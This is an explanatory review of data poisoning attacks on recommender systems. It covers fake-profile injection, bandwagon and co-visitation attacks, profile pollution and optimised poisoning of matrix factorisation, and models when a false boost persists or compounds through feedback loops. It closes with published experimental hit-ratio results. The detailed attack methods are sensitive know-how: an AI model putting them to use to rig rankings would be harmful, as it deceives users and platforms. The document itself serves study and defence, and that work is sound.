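# Data poisoning attacks on recommender systems and their persistence over time

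## How recommenders learn from users, and how fake data misleads them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items (videos, products, posts) that an online service shows to each user. It learns what to show mostly from interactions, which are records of what users do with items, such as clicks, views, ratings, likes and purchases. A data poisoning attack adds false interactions to the real ones so that the system later shows some item more or less often than it otherwise would. Sellers and publishers have a motive to cheat because a high place in the recommendations of a shop, video service or social network is worth money. Researchers have studied these attacks since at least 2004, at first under the name "shilling".

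Much of that research measures how far an attacker can move an item at one moment. The later effects are less clear. When a recommender wrongly promotes an item, real users see it and some click on it, and the system then learns from those clicks too. The boost might therefore outlast the attack, or even grow.

### One item's way round the system

Each time a service shows a new video to a user, that counts as an exposure, whether or not the user does anything. Some users click, and the service stores the clicks. Later it retrains its model, updating it on newer data. The updated model gives the video a new score, which changes the lists that determine who sees the video next. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe this cycle as a feedback loop that can magnify small distortions, because popular items get more exposure, collect more interactions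 and so look more relevant to the model. They add in passing that the reward for early engagement explains why people pay for click farms and bots.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) illustrates one turn of the loop by following a post through the code that the social network X released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, such as a like or a reply, and the post's score is based on a weighted sum of these estimates. The release leaves out the model and the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of engagement counts. Before scoring, the code also drops every post older than 48 hours. This limits how long a boost to one post could last in the ranked feed, although a boost to the account behind it could carry over to later posts.

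Services feed user behavior back into their recommenders at different speeds. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes industrial recommenders that train on a stream of interactions, with each version of the model starting from the one before. At the online marketplace Allegro, according to *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026), engineers retrain one product-matching model periodically and refresh its search index every day. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TAGR*, built an advertising recommender that updates its representation of a user whenever that user does something new. A click can therefore change the user's own recommendations immediately, through their history, and other people's later, through a retrained model.

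Some interactions don't come from recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models users who sometimes pick from the recommended list and sometimes choose on their own among items they already know. The more often they choose on their own, the less a change in the lists can reinforce itself through the feedback loop.

### Learning from other people's clicks

Most of the attacks in this field aim at collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of many users and needs no knowledge of what the items contain. The simplest version counts which items people view together. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, set out the arithmetic behind lists of the type "people who viewed this also viewed". Let *w*<sub>ij</sub> be the number of times users visited both item *i* and item *j*, and let *w*<sub>i</sub>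 and *w*<sub>j</sub> be the total visits to each. The similarity of the two items is then

*s*<sub>ij</sub> = *w*<sub>ij</sub> / *f*(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>)

where *f* corrects for popularity. The version that YouTube's engineers published uses the product *w*<sub>i</sub> × *w*<sub>j</sub>, and Amazon's uses the square root of that product. Beside each item, the service lists the items most similar to it.

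Matrix factorisation works with geometry instead of counts. It gives every user *u* a vector *p*<sub>u</sub> and every item *i* a vector *q*<sub>i</sub>, each typically 20 to 100 numbers long, and scores the pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

score(*u*, *i*) = *p*<sub>u</sub> · *q*<sub>i</sub>

Training adjusts the numbers in the vectors until the scores come close to a large table that has a 1 where a user acted on an item and a 0 where the service has no record. The vectors are far shorter than the rows of the table, so the model cannot memorise every cell and has to reuse patterns. As a result, users with similar histories end up with vectors that point in similar directions. This method dates from the 2000s, but today's standard design for finding candidates still usually compares user and item vectors with a dot product. De Pasquale and colleagues explain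 that one neural network now produces the user's vector and another produces the item's. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes this design in the newer code that X has published.

A fake profile is an account that the attacker runs and whose interactions are made up. An invented service with four users and four items is enough to show its effect. Item P is popular. Item T is the target item, which the attacker wants the service to show more often, and no real user has interacted with it yet. The attacker adds one row to the table, a fake profile that likes both P and T. The last two columns give each real user's score for T under matrix factorisation with two numbers per vector, fitted to the table by least squares.

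| User | P | Q | R | T | Score for T without the fake profile | Score for T with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Fake profile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |

The fake profile likes P, so training turns the profile's vector towards the direction that P's fans share. The profile also likes T, so training turns T's vector towards the profile's. This brings T's vector close to those of Ann, Ben and Cara, none of whom has seen T. T's score rises most for Cara, whose history is most like the fake profile's. T now scores well above Q and R, which score 0.05 each, and tops Cara's list of new items. T's vector moves away from that of Dev, who does not like P.

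Counting gives a similar result with a simpler calculation. After the fake row is added, P has four visits, T has one, and one profile has visited both, so their similarity under the product formula is 1/(4 × 1) = 0.25. P and Q also share one visitor, but Q has two visits, so their similarity is 1/(4 × 2) = 0.125. T ranks first in P's list, partly because it has so few visits that the formula divides by a small number. YouTube's published system guards against this by leaving out items whose popularity falls below a threshold.

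Real attackers control a much smaller share of accounts than the one in five in the toy table, but a very small share can apparently be enough. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports more exposure for the target with fake users making up as little as 0.05% of the total, in tests on four public datasets. There is also evidence that the pull in the toy table occurs in real data. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), Tang, Wen and Wang used check-in records from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. They designed fake users to attack a model that multiplies vectors, then trained a different model, which scores by distance, on the same poisoned records. The target rose in that model too, and they concluded that fake users pull it towards real users in the shared space.

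Linking the target item to a popular one is a recurring tactic in the literature. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the older hand-made methods as the "bandwagon attack". According to *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), such rules make fake users resemble real ones and make the target occur together with chosen items. *AlignPoison* (2026) applies the idea to generative recommenders, which generate the next item's code much as a language model generates the next word. Its attacker can inject only made-up histories, and uses popular items as the default cue after which the target should appear.

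### Kinds of attack

*Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines a poisoning attack as one that injects crafted data into a model's training to steer its final recommendations. Some attackers, such as a rival platform, might want to spoil a service's recommendations in general. Most research concerns attacks that promote or demote a single target item, so that the system recommends it to more or fewer users. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) measures success by the hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the target. It treats demotion as a special case of promotion, since an attacker who promotes enough competing items pushes the target off the list. In their tests on YouTube, Yang, Gong and Cai needed more fake visits to demote a video than to promote one, because they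 had to promote several videos to displace one.

Attackers usually poison a recommender with fake profiles, a method older papers call "profile injection". *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) represents these profiles as extra rows below the real ones in the same table of zeros and ones. The service has no labels separating the real rows from the fake ones.

Profile pollution puts false entries into a real user's history, so the recommender shows that user items the attacker chose. In one known method, a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site without the visitor's knowledge. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method against YouTube, Amazon and Google search, and note that it is hard to do at scale. They place profile pollution at "testing time", when a finished model is in use, and poisoning at "training time", when the model is still learning.

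The same distinction applies in other areas of machine-learning security. An attacker can alter an input to a trained model, for example by adding faint noise to a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it. This leaves the model unchanged, and the error is limited to that input. Poisoning changes what the model has learned, so it also affects people whose inputs the attacker never altered. The distinction is less clear for recommenders, because a polluted user history is both an input and a stored record that the next retraining may well use.

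Tang and colleagues write the poisoner's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *X* be the real interactions, *X̂* the fake ones, and θ the model's parameters:

choose *X̂* to minimise *L*<sub>adv</sub>(*R*<sub>θ\*</sub>), where θ\* minimises *L*<sub>train</sub>(*X*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>) + *L*<sub>train</sub>(*X̂*, *R̂*<sub>θ</sub>)

*R* stands for the model's scores for real users and *R̂* for its scores for fake ones. The inner problem is ordinary training on the mixed data, and *L*<sub>train</sub> measures how badly the scores fit the records. The outer problem is the attacker's, and *L*<sub>adv</sub> is small when real users' scores for the target are high compared with their scores for everything else. The formula includes one round of training and keeps *X* fixed, so it leaves out real users who see the promoted item and click on it. It therefore can't be used to tell what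 effect even an optimal attack will have a week later.

### Three questions about time

People who call an attack "persistent" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **Does the false data stay in the store?** This is a matter of record-keeping. Fake clicks remain until somebody finds and deletes them, or until the service discards old records.
- **Does the ranking stay changed after the attacker stops?** The word "persistence" will mean this and nothing else from here on.
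- **Does the effect grow?** Compounding means that the added exposure brings genuine interactions, and that these raise the item further. A genuine interaction is one by a real user, including one that happened only because the attack put the item in view.

Fake data and its effect on rankings can last for different lengths of time. Fake clicks may stay in the store for years while newer data outweighs them and the promoted item falls back to its old rank. An operator may also delete every fake click and find the item still ranked high, because real people clicked on it in the meantime and those clicks are genuine. A boost may also hold steady for months without growing.

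A slow update can also make an attack's effect look persistent. Yang, Gong and Cai found that recommendation lists took 24 to 48 hours to change after their fake visits, so a ranking that is still distorted the morning after an attack may be distorted only because the system has not updated yet.

Research on language models uses "persistent" in another sense. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls poisoning persistent when its influence survives defences, further training or a change of task. In those cases, a trace of the poisoning remains inside the model. A recommender model may lose every trace of the fake profiles and still rank the promoted item highly, because the service has gathered new data that favours the item.

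The hypothesis to test is that poisoning persists and compounds in recommenders in a way that it usually does not in image classifiers. This could happen because a recommender's lists largely determine which clicks it collects for later training, while an image classifier's labels do not normally determine which pictures it trains on next.

But the claim holds only if the extra exposure brings in enough genuine interactions and retraining turns them into enough further exposure, and neither is certain. A model that predicts click rates also learns from showings that brought no click, so showing a dull item to many people can lower its predicted click rate. After the attacker stops, whether an item's surplus of stored interactions shrinks, holds steady or grows depends on its growth factor, the ratio of the surplus in one period to the surplus in the period before. To measure that factor,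 a researcher has to keep observing after the last fake click, through at least one retraining, while users react to the new lists, and compare the result with what would have happened without the attack.

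## Theory: when a false boost outlasts the attack

An item's growth factor has two parts: how much of its old data the service still counts after a week, and how many genuine interactions that data attracts that week by keeping the item in view. After the attacker stops, the surplus shrinks if the parts add up to less than one and grows if they add up to more. Three small models illustrate how this works and where it gets complicated. Their numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimated from any real service.

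### Decay with feedback

The simplest model follows one item from week to week:

*s*(*t*+1) = (*r* + *g*) · *s*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

Here *s*(*t*) is the item's surplus in week *t*, the number of stored interactions it has beyond what it would have had without the attack. A share *r* of the surplus still counts a week later, and *r* is below one if the service discards old records or gives them less weight. Each stored interaction attracts *g* genuine ones per week, so the growth factor is *r* + *g*. The attacker adds *a*(*t*) fake interactions in week *t*.

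Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 fake clicks at the start and then stops, and *r* is 0.9. The surplus then develops as follows.

| Weeks after the attack | *g* = 0 | *g* = 0.08 | *g* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 590 | 904 | 1,104 |
| 10 | 349 | 817 | 1,219 |
| 20 | 122 | 668 | 1,486 |
| 52 | 4 | 350 | 2,800 |

Without feedback, the surplus halves in under seven weeks. With *g* at 0.08, halving takes about 34 weeks, so the boost can last for much of a year without ever growing. With *g* at 0.12, the surplus grows by 2% a week. The decaying and growing cases differ by four clicks a week for every hundred stored, which would be hard to detect in a few weeks of noisy data.

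Now suppose that *g* is 0.08 and the operator finds and deletes every fake click in week five. The surplus by then is 903.9 clicks, of which 590.5 (1,000 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>) are fake. Deleting those leaves about 313 genuine clicks that the attack caused, which then shrink by 2% a week. If *g* is 0.12, the same clean-up leaves about 514 clicks, which grow back to 1,000 in another 34 weeks even though no fake clicks remain.

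The model has two obvious flaws. It puts no limit on the growth in its last column, and it leaves out the other items. A surplus that grows by 2% a week shrinks as a share of the total if the rest of the service grows by 5%.

### Two items competing for clicks

Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, deals with shares instead of counts. An urn holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. To apply this to a recommender, let the two colours represent two items and each ball a recorded click. Each new click then goes to an item with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. The items are equally good, and users follow only past popularity.

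If two items start with 10 clicks each, each has an expected long-run share of 1/2 by symmetry. An attacker who adds 10 fake clicks to one item gives it 20 of the 30 clicks and raises its expected long-run share to 2/3, because the expected share doesn't change from one click to the next. If an item has a share *x* of *T* clicks, the next click goes to it with probability *x*, so its expected share after that click is (*xT* + *x*)/(*T* + 1) = *x*.

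Deleting the ten fake clicks immediately would restore the item's share to 1/2, but deleting them after 300 further clicks hardly helps. The item expects to receive 200 of those clicks, instead of the 150 it would expect without the attack, which gives it 220 out of 330. Removing the ten fakes then leaves it with 210 out of 320, a share of about 0.656, because real users supplied all but a small part of its lead.

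The lead in share persists but doesn't compound. The surplus in clicks grows from 10 to 60 over the same period because total clicks are growing too. An item with a growth factor above one is therefore gaining on its rivals only if that factor also exceeds the growth factor of the whole store.

Fake clicks help an attacker most when the promoted item and its competitors are all new. If each item already had 1,000 clicks, ten fake clicks would raise the promoted item's expected share only to 0.502.

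The urn also shows why one item's history proves little. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact result. The share of red balls is certain to settle, but at a random value. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the final share of red follows the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. With one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If two items start with 10 clicks each, either one has about a 6% chance of settling above 2/3 without any attack. The attacked item has about a 3% chance of ending up behind. A researcher therefore needs many items or many runs to measure an attack's effect.

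### A place on the list

Recommendation lists have a fixed number of places, so an item that scores just below the last place may get no exposure at all. Suppose that the service shows the item only if its surplus is at least 500, and that a place on the list brings 80 genuine clicks a week, however large the surplus is. As before, 90% of the surplus carries over each week.

A push of 1,000 fakes puts the item on the list. The surplus falls to 980 in the first week and levels off at 800, where it gains and loses 80 clicks a week, so the boost becomes permanent but doesn't grow. A push of 400 doesn't get the item onto the list, so it brings no genuine clicks, and the surplus shrinks to about 139 after ten weeks. Two pushes of 400 a week apart do work, because the second raises the surplus to 760. Doubling the number of fakes only doubles the effect in the decay model, but with a threshold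 it can turn a boost that fades into one that lasts.

Deleting the fakes now ends the boost only if the operator does it early enough. After nine weeks, the genuine part of the surplus is 490. If the operator deletes the fakes then, the item drops off the list and the boost dies away. After ten weeks, the genuine part is 521, which is enough to keep the item on the list without the fakes, and the surplus climbs back towards 800.

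Real services rank items against each other, so the threshold would move as competitors gain and lose clicks. But this kind of model has two stable levels, zero and 800, and one temporary boost can move an item from one to the other. Researchers can look for such thresholds in simulations where the recommender retrains on its own results.

### When users' tastes change too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop that runs through the user's interests instead of the database. In their model, seeing an item changes the user's interest in it, which affects whether the user clicks next time. They call the process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the weak form, interest makes ever larger swings but may return in between. In the strong form, it moves away for good.

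Their simplest version has the same shape as the decay model. If μ<sub>t</sub> is the user's interest at step *t*, then

μ<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + *k*) · μ<sub>t</sub> + *b*

The number 1 + *k* plays the same role as *r* + *g*. If it lies between −1 and 1, interest settles at −*b*/*k* wherever it started. If it exceeds 1, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at −*b*/*k*. In another version, interest rises when it is above a threshold and falls when it is below. If the threshold eventually moves no faster than interest does, and interest keeps moving far enough, interest goes to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of the threshold it started.

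Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who sees 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item raises the user's interest in it by a fixed amount, and seeing it without clicking lowers that interest by the same amount. For some items, they reversed the two effects. They compared five ways of choosing what to show. All except random choice soon narrowed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. An idealised recommender that knew in advance how strongly each item reinforces itself narrowed fastest.

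The model has only one user and no attacker, but it suggests what extra exposure would do. For an item with ordinary reinforcement, the user's interest rises on average only if they are more likely than not to click. Showing the item more often makes their interest rise or fall faster. False promotion would therefore help an item that users already rather like and hurt one that bores them. If tastes do shift this way, an attack also changes users' interests, and cleaning the data would not undo that change.

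Jiang and colleagues show that runaway interest, their degenerate outcome, is possible under fairly mild assumptions about how interest changes. They acknowledge that real interest is hard to observe, and measurements are needed to find out how often it runs away.

### When retraining forgets a push

Performative prediction is the most general theory of models that shape their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for cases in which a prediction changes the thing predicted. For example, when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest, it makes default more likely. The paper's examples include recommendations that shape what people consume.

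Let θ be the model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use. Retraining picks the parameters that best fit the data produced by the previous model:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from *D*(θ<sub>t</sub>)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. The main theorem says when retraining gets there. It uses three numbers:

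- ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by a given amount.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a large γ means that the data pin the model down firmly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining two different models, each on the data it produces, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, every retraining brings the two closer, and repeated retraining leads any starting model to the same stable point.

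Perdomo and colleagues don't apply the theorem to poisoning, but it implies that if its conditions hold, later retraining will undo the effect of an attack that distorts the data once. Such an attack only changes the model's starting point.

In one of their examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as a click, from a feature that is either +1 or −1. The true effect of the feature is μ, and the model's estimate θ adds εθ to it because people respond to the prediction. Retraining then gives θ<sub>t+1</sub> = μ + εθ<sub>t</sub>, with a stable point at μ/(1 − ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable point is 0.25. If an attack pushes the estimate to 0.75, the next three retrainings give 0.35, 0.27 and 0.254, which is almost back to the stable point. The estimate stays above the 0.2 that would hold if nobody responded to predictions, because the feedback loop permanently amplifies the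 item's real appeal, but not the attack.

This reassurance may not extend to real recommenders, because its conditions are demanding. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss doesn't curve upwards enough, if its slope can jump, or if people react too strongly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that failure is already possible when the factor is exactly one. Matrix factorisation breaks the first condition because it multiplies two sets of learned numbers, which makes its loss non-convex. A list with a fixed number of places breaks the smooth link between model and data, because a tiny change in score can decide whether an item gets any exposure. Retraining can fail to converge without compounding, however. In one of the counterexamples, the model flips between two values forever.

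The original theory also has no memory. The data in each round depend only on the model now in use, whereas a recommender's store contains clicks from earlier rounds. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to populations whose current state depends on their previous one. One of their examples shows how much difference that makes. Let *d* be the outcome that the model has to predict:

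*d*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1 + ε*d*<sub>t</sub> + εθ<sub>t+1</sub>

Retraining sets θ<sub>t+1</sub> equal to *d*<sub>t</sub>, so a disturbance carries into the next round through both the memory term and the model. Each round multiplies it by 2ε, compared with ε in a system without memory. The factor 2ε is the sum *r* + *g* from the decay model, with both parts equal to ε. Memory can therefore sustain a boost that would fade under the feedback loop alone. With ε at 0.6, for example, a boost shrinks by 40% per round without memory and grows by 20% with it.

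Several services can also reinforce each other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites an earlier condition for several learners that influence a shared population, which requires the squares of their individual factors εβ/γ to add up to less than one. Three platforms with a factor of 0.5 each satisfy this condition, but adding a fourth would violate it. This matters when people discover an item on one service and then look for it on another.

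### Stable doesn't mean honest

Recent theoretical results avoid the demanding conditions. Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how people respond to predictions. They consider learners with "no regret", whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has this property when the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such a learner picks at random among all the models it has used so far, the mixture approaches stability. A similar result holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, and they give music playlists as an example. They conclude that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops.

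Stability here means that no other fixed model would fit the collected data better on average. A poisoned recommender can meet this condition even if the data would have looked different without the attack. In the threshold model, a recommender that lists the promoted item and predicts 80 clicks a week is right, because the item gets 80 clicks when it is on the list. A recommender that leaves the item off the list and predicts no clicks is also right. Both are stable, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a service will end up with. In Pólya's urn, every possible share is self-confirming in this way.

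If there are several stable points, the model's past state can determine which one it reaches. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) maps out which starting points lead to which equilibrium under repeated gradient descent, and predicts that the starting point will matter in many real settings. A false boost can last if the attack pushes the model into a region that leads to a different equilibrium; otherwise it fades.

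Popularity feedback doesn't always create several possible outcomes, though. *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties* (2016) models a market of buyers linked in a network. A recommender in the network suggests products in proportion to their past popularity, yet the market always converges to a unique limit. So a service ranking by popularity is not enough to show that a false boost will last. Whether it lasts depends on what else influences users' choices.

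### Attackers who keep pushing

So far the attacker has acted once or twice and then left. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) consider an attacker who stays. They treat the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. A model learns from a stream of data, one point at a time, and the attacker sees each point before the model does and may alter it. Each step adds a penalty that depends on how far the model is from where the attacker wants it and how much the attacker changed the data. The attacker tries to keep the total penalty low over the long run, counting later steps slightly less than earlier ones.

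The first test used a model that sorts numbers into two clusters. The true centres were −1 and +1, the model started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing scored 3,643, where lower is better. A greedy attacker, who minimised the score for each step separately, did only slightly better at 3,372. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead scored 1,265, close to the 1,256 of an idealised attacker who knew all the future data. The planner made large changes early to drive the model quickly to the target, then needed only small ones to hold it there. The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets.

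Zhang and colleagues mention online shopping as a setting where such attacks are easy, but their model has no feedback from users. The clean data always come from the same distribution, regardless of the model's output, so they keep pulling the model back and the attacker has to keep intervening. When the attacker did nothing in the cluster test, the model converged to the true centres.

A recommender could greatly reduce the number of fake clicks needed to maintain a boost. In the decay model, an attacker who wants to keep a surplus of 1,000 has to replace what the system loses each week, which is (1 − *r* − *g*) × 1,000. Without feedback, that takes 100 fake clicks a week. With *g* at 0.08 it takes 20, and from 0.1 upwards it takes none, because real users' clicks replace the loss. This also makes persistence harder to identify on live platforms, since a boost that seems to have outlasted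 an attack may depend on a small, unnoticed attack that is still running.

### What weakens the loop

Users can break the loop by ignoring the item, if the recommender counts ignored showings against it. Suppose that each stored click brings four extra showings a week and that users click on 3% of them. If the recommender learns only from clicks, *g* is 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, and the boost compounds. If each ignored showing also subtracts a hundredth of a click, *g* falls to about 0.08, and the surplus shrinks. If it subtracts four hundredths, *g* becomes negative, and the boost disappears faster than if nobody had seen the item.

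The audience is also finite. Many recommenders stop offering people what they already have. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) models one that lists only items the user has not yet collected. If each interested person clicks once, *g* falls in proportion to the number who are left. With *r* at 0.9 and *g* starting at 0.12, the growth factor drops below one once more than a sixth of the interested audience has clicked. Growth in the decay model is then no longer endless. A niche product runs out of new buyers quickly, but a song that people replay may not run out of listeners for a long time.

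Under random exploration, the service shows some items regardless of their scores. These showings don't depend on the item's surplus, so they add nothing to *g*. If a service fills a fifth of its places at random, a *g* of 0.12 falls to 0.096, and the growth factor falls from 1.02 to 0.996. The effect is stronger in urn models. Pemantle describes a variant called Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds a few balls of the colour not drawn, and the share always returns to 1/2 eventually, however few are added.

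But the false boost may take a very long time to fade. If one click in ten goes to an item picked at random and the rest follow past shares, the attacked item's lead halves only when the total number of clicks has grown about a thousandfold, from 30 to roughly 30,000. A little randomness can even backfire. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, those interests became extreme faster, because the noise helped the recommender find the most self-reinforcing items. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. They had better results with a steady supply of new items, which limits how often a user sees any one of them.

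The most direct remedy in the decay model is to discount old data faster. If the service keeps only half of its old data's weight each week instead of 90%, and *g* stays at 0.08, 4 of the original 1,000 clicks remain after ten weeks. In practice *g* might not stay the same, because when the service holds less data, each click makes up a larger part of it and may move the ranking more.

Singh, Alajaji and Gharesifard (2020), in *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems*, analyse a network of Pólya urns with short memory, designed for epidemics. Each added ball leaves its urn after a fixed number of further draws, and only the original balls stay permanently. When all the urns start alike and follow the same rules, the effect of past draws eventually disappears. For the two items with 10 permanent clicks each, this would bring the expected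 share back to 1/2 after an attack.

The permanent balls are essential to that result. If every click expires, one item will eventually receive all the clicks within the memory window. The other then has none left and can never be drawn again. Something similar happened in simulations by Zeng and colleagues, which started from real film ratings and repeatedly replaced each user's oldest choice with a new one. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and 1 when one item receives every choice. On the MovieLens ratings, it rose from 0.67 to 0.88 under a recommender that did not correct for popularity, and fell to 0.31 under one with a strong correction. Switching from the strong correction to none completely reversed the equality, but switching from none to the strong correction only partly reversed the concentration, because the recommender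 had no data on items that had lost their last users. An attack that keeps rival items off the recommendation lists for long enough could also leave them without users, and this effect could persist after the service has discarded the fake clicks.

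## Experiments that poison recorded data and train once

A false boost can last or grow only if the fake profiles first give the target item some exposure. The theory assumes this happens, and most poisoning experiments measure it. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers take a public dataset of real interactions, such as MovieLens film ratings or Amazon reviews, and pick a target item. They train a recommender on the data and count how many real users have the target among their top 10 or 20 recommendations. Then they add the fake profiles, retrain the model from scratch and count again.

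This comparison isolates the effect of the fake profiles better than a test on a live service could. Both training runs use the same real data, so any change in the hit ratio comes from the fake profiles or from the randomness of training. Researchers can average out that randomness by repeating the test with other targets and more training runs. The test also doesn't expose real customers to manipulated recommendations.

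### The attacker's problem

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, wrote down the attacker's two-level problem for matrix factorisation:

choose the fake ratings to maximise *h*(*t*), given that the service then picks the vectors *p* and *q* that minimise

Σ (*r*<sub>ui</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub> · *q*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ(Σ |*p*<sub>u</sub>|² + Σ |*q*<sub>i</sub>|²)

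Here *h*(*t*) is the hit ratio of the target *t*, and *r*<sub>ui</sub> is the rating that user *u* gave item *i*. The first sum covers both real and fake ratings. The λ term penalises long vectors to reduce overfitting. Each fake user may rate only a limited number of items, and the ratings must be whole numbers.

The attacker must choose the fake ratings before the service trains its model. To judge whether changing one fake rating helps, the attacker has to predict the model that training would then produce. Finding the best set of fake ratings exactly is impractical for datasets of realistic size. The hit ratio also changes in jumps, because a target item that rises from 500th to 11th in a user's ranking adds nothing to it if the user is shown only ten items.

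Fang and colleagues therefore replaced the hit ratio with a smooth substitute. Each item on a user's list adds 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*/*b*</sup>) to the attacker's loss, where *x* is the item's predicted score minus the target's. They set *b* to 0.01, so an item that scores 0.02 above the target adds 0.88, and one that scores 0.02 below it adds 0.12. The total is roughly the number of listed items that score higher than the target. They also estimated how a small change in a fake rating would shift the items' vectors, so they didn't have to retrain the model for every trial.

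Such attacks are approximations, so a better optimiser might do more damage with the same accounts. But many of the experiments give the attacker knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get, so their results can overstate the danger.

### From crude bots to optimised profiles

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ran an early version of the experiment on MovieLens data with 7,463 users and 3,404 films. They added 25, 50 or 100 bots, each of which gave the highest rating to 22 target films. In the stronger of their two attacks, the bots rated every other film near its average. This attack was crude because an operator could easily notice accounts that had rated thousands of films. Lam and Riedl looked at the first 40 recommendations because half of all MovieLens searches ended by that point.

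The result depended heavily on the algorithm. One of the two algorithms finds people with similar ratings and recommends what those people liked. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 target films. With 100 bots, the average was about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The other algorithm compares items instead of people, and the same bots raised its average only from 0.24 to about 0.52. An attack meant to demote the targets in this item-based system, using 100 bots with random ratings, instead increased their appearances by 333%.

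Lam and Riedl also found that films with few ratings were the easiest to push in the user-based system. None of the attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy might have missed them.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with optimisation. Their attacker knows everything about the recommender and makes the fake profiles resemble ordinary users. They conceded that assuming complete knowledge seems extreme, but defended it as a way to test a system against a highly motivated opponent. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes their "availability" attack, which maximises the system's errors until the system is useless. Their other attacks target chosen items or combine the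 two aims.

Fang and colleagues argued that Li and colleagues' method was inefficient because it was designed to change predictions throughout the table, when only the top of each list matters. They compared the two approaches on data from the review site Yelp, with 11,534 users, 25,229 items and ten randomly chosen targets. The figures below are the share of real users with the target in their top 10. Those for Li and colleagues' method are from the version that imitates normal users.

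| Fake users, relative to real users | None | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' attack | 0.15% | 2.6% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 64.3% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 0.15% | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% |

In the best-known result, at 0.5%, 58 fake accounts increased the number of users with the target in their lists 150-fold, from about 17 to about 2,600. Most of this effect did not depend on the new method, since the 2016 attack produced a 117-fold increase.

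The hit ratio rose most steeply between 35 fake accounts (0.3%) and 58, where it more than tripled. Going from 3% to 5% raised it by only a quarter. A ten-item recommendation list would produce this pattern if the target's score overtook the tenth-best item's for many users at about the same time.

These figures assume that the attacker has all the ratings and knows the model's settings. With only part of the ratings, the attack was weaker but still worked. Fang and colleagues also tried filtering out suspected fakes before training, which cut the 22.6% to 4.7%.

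In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked a model that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They trained the model 30 times for each test because its results varied from run to run. They report that, on data from the music service Last.fm, adding 5% fake users got unpopular artists recommended to about 52.6 times more users.

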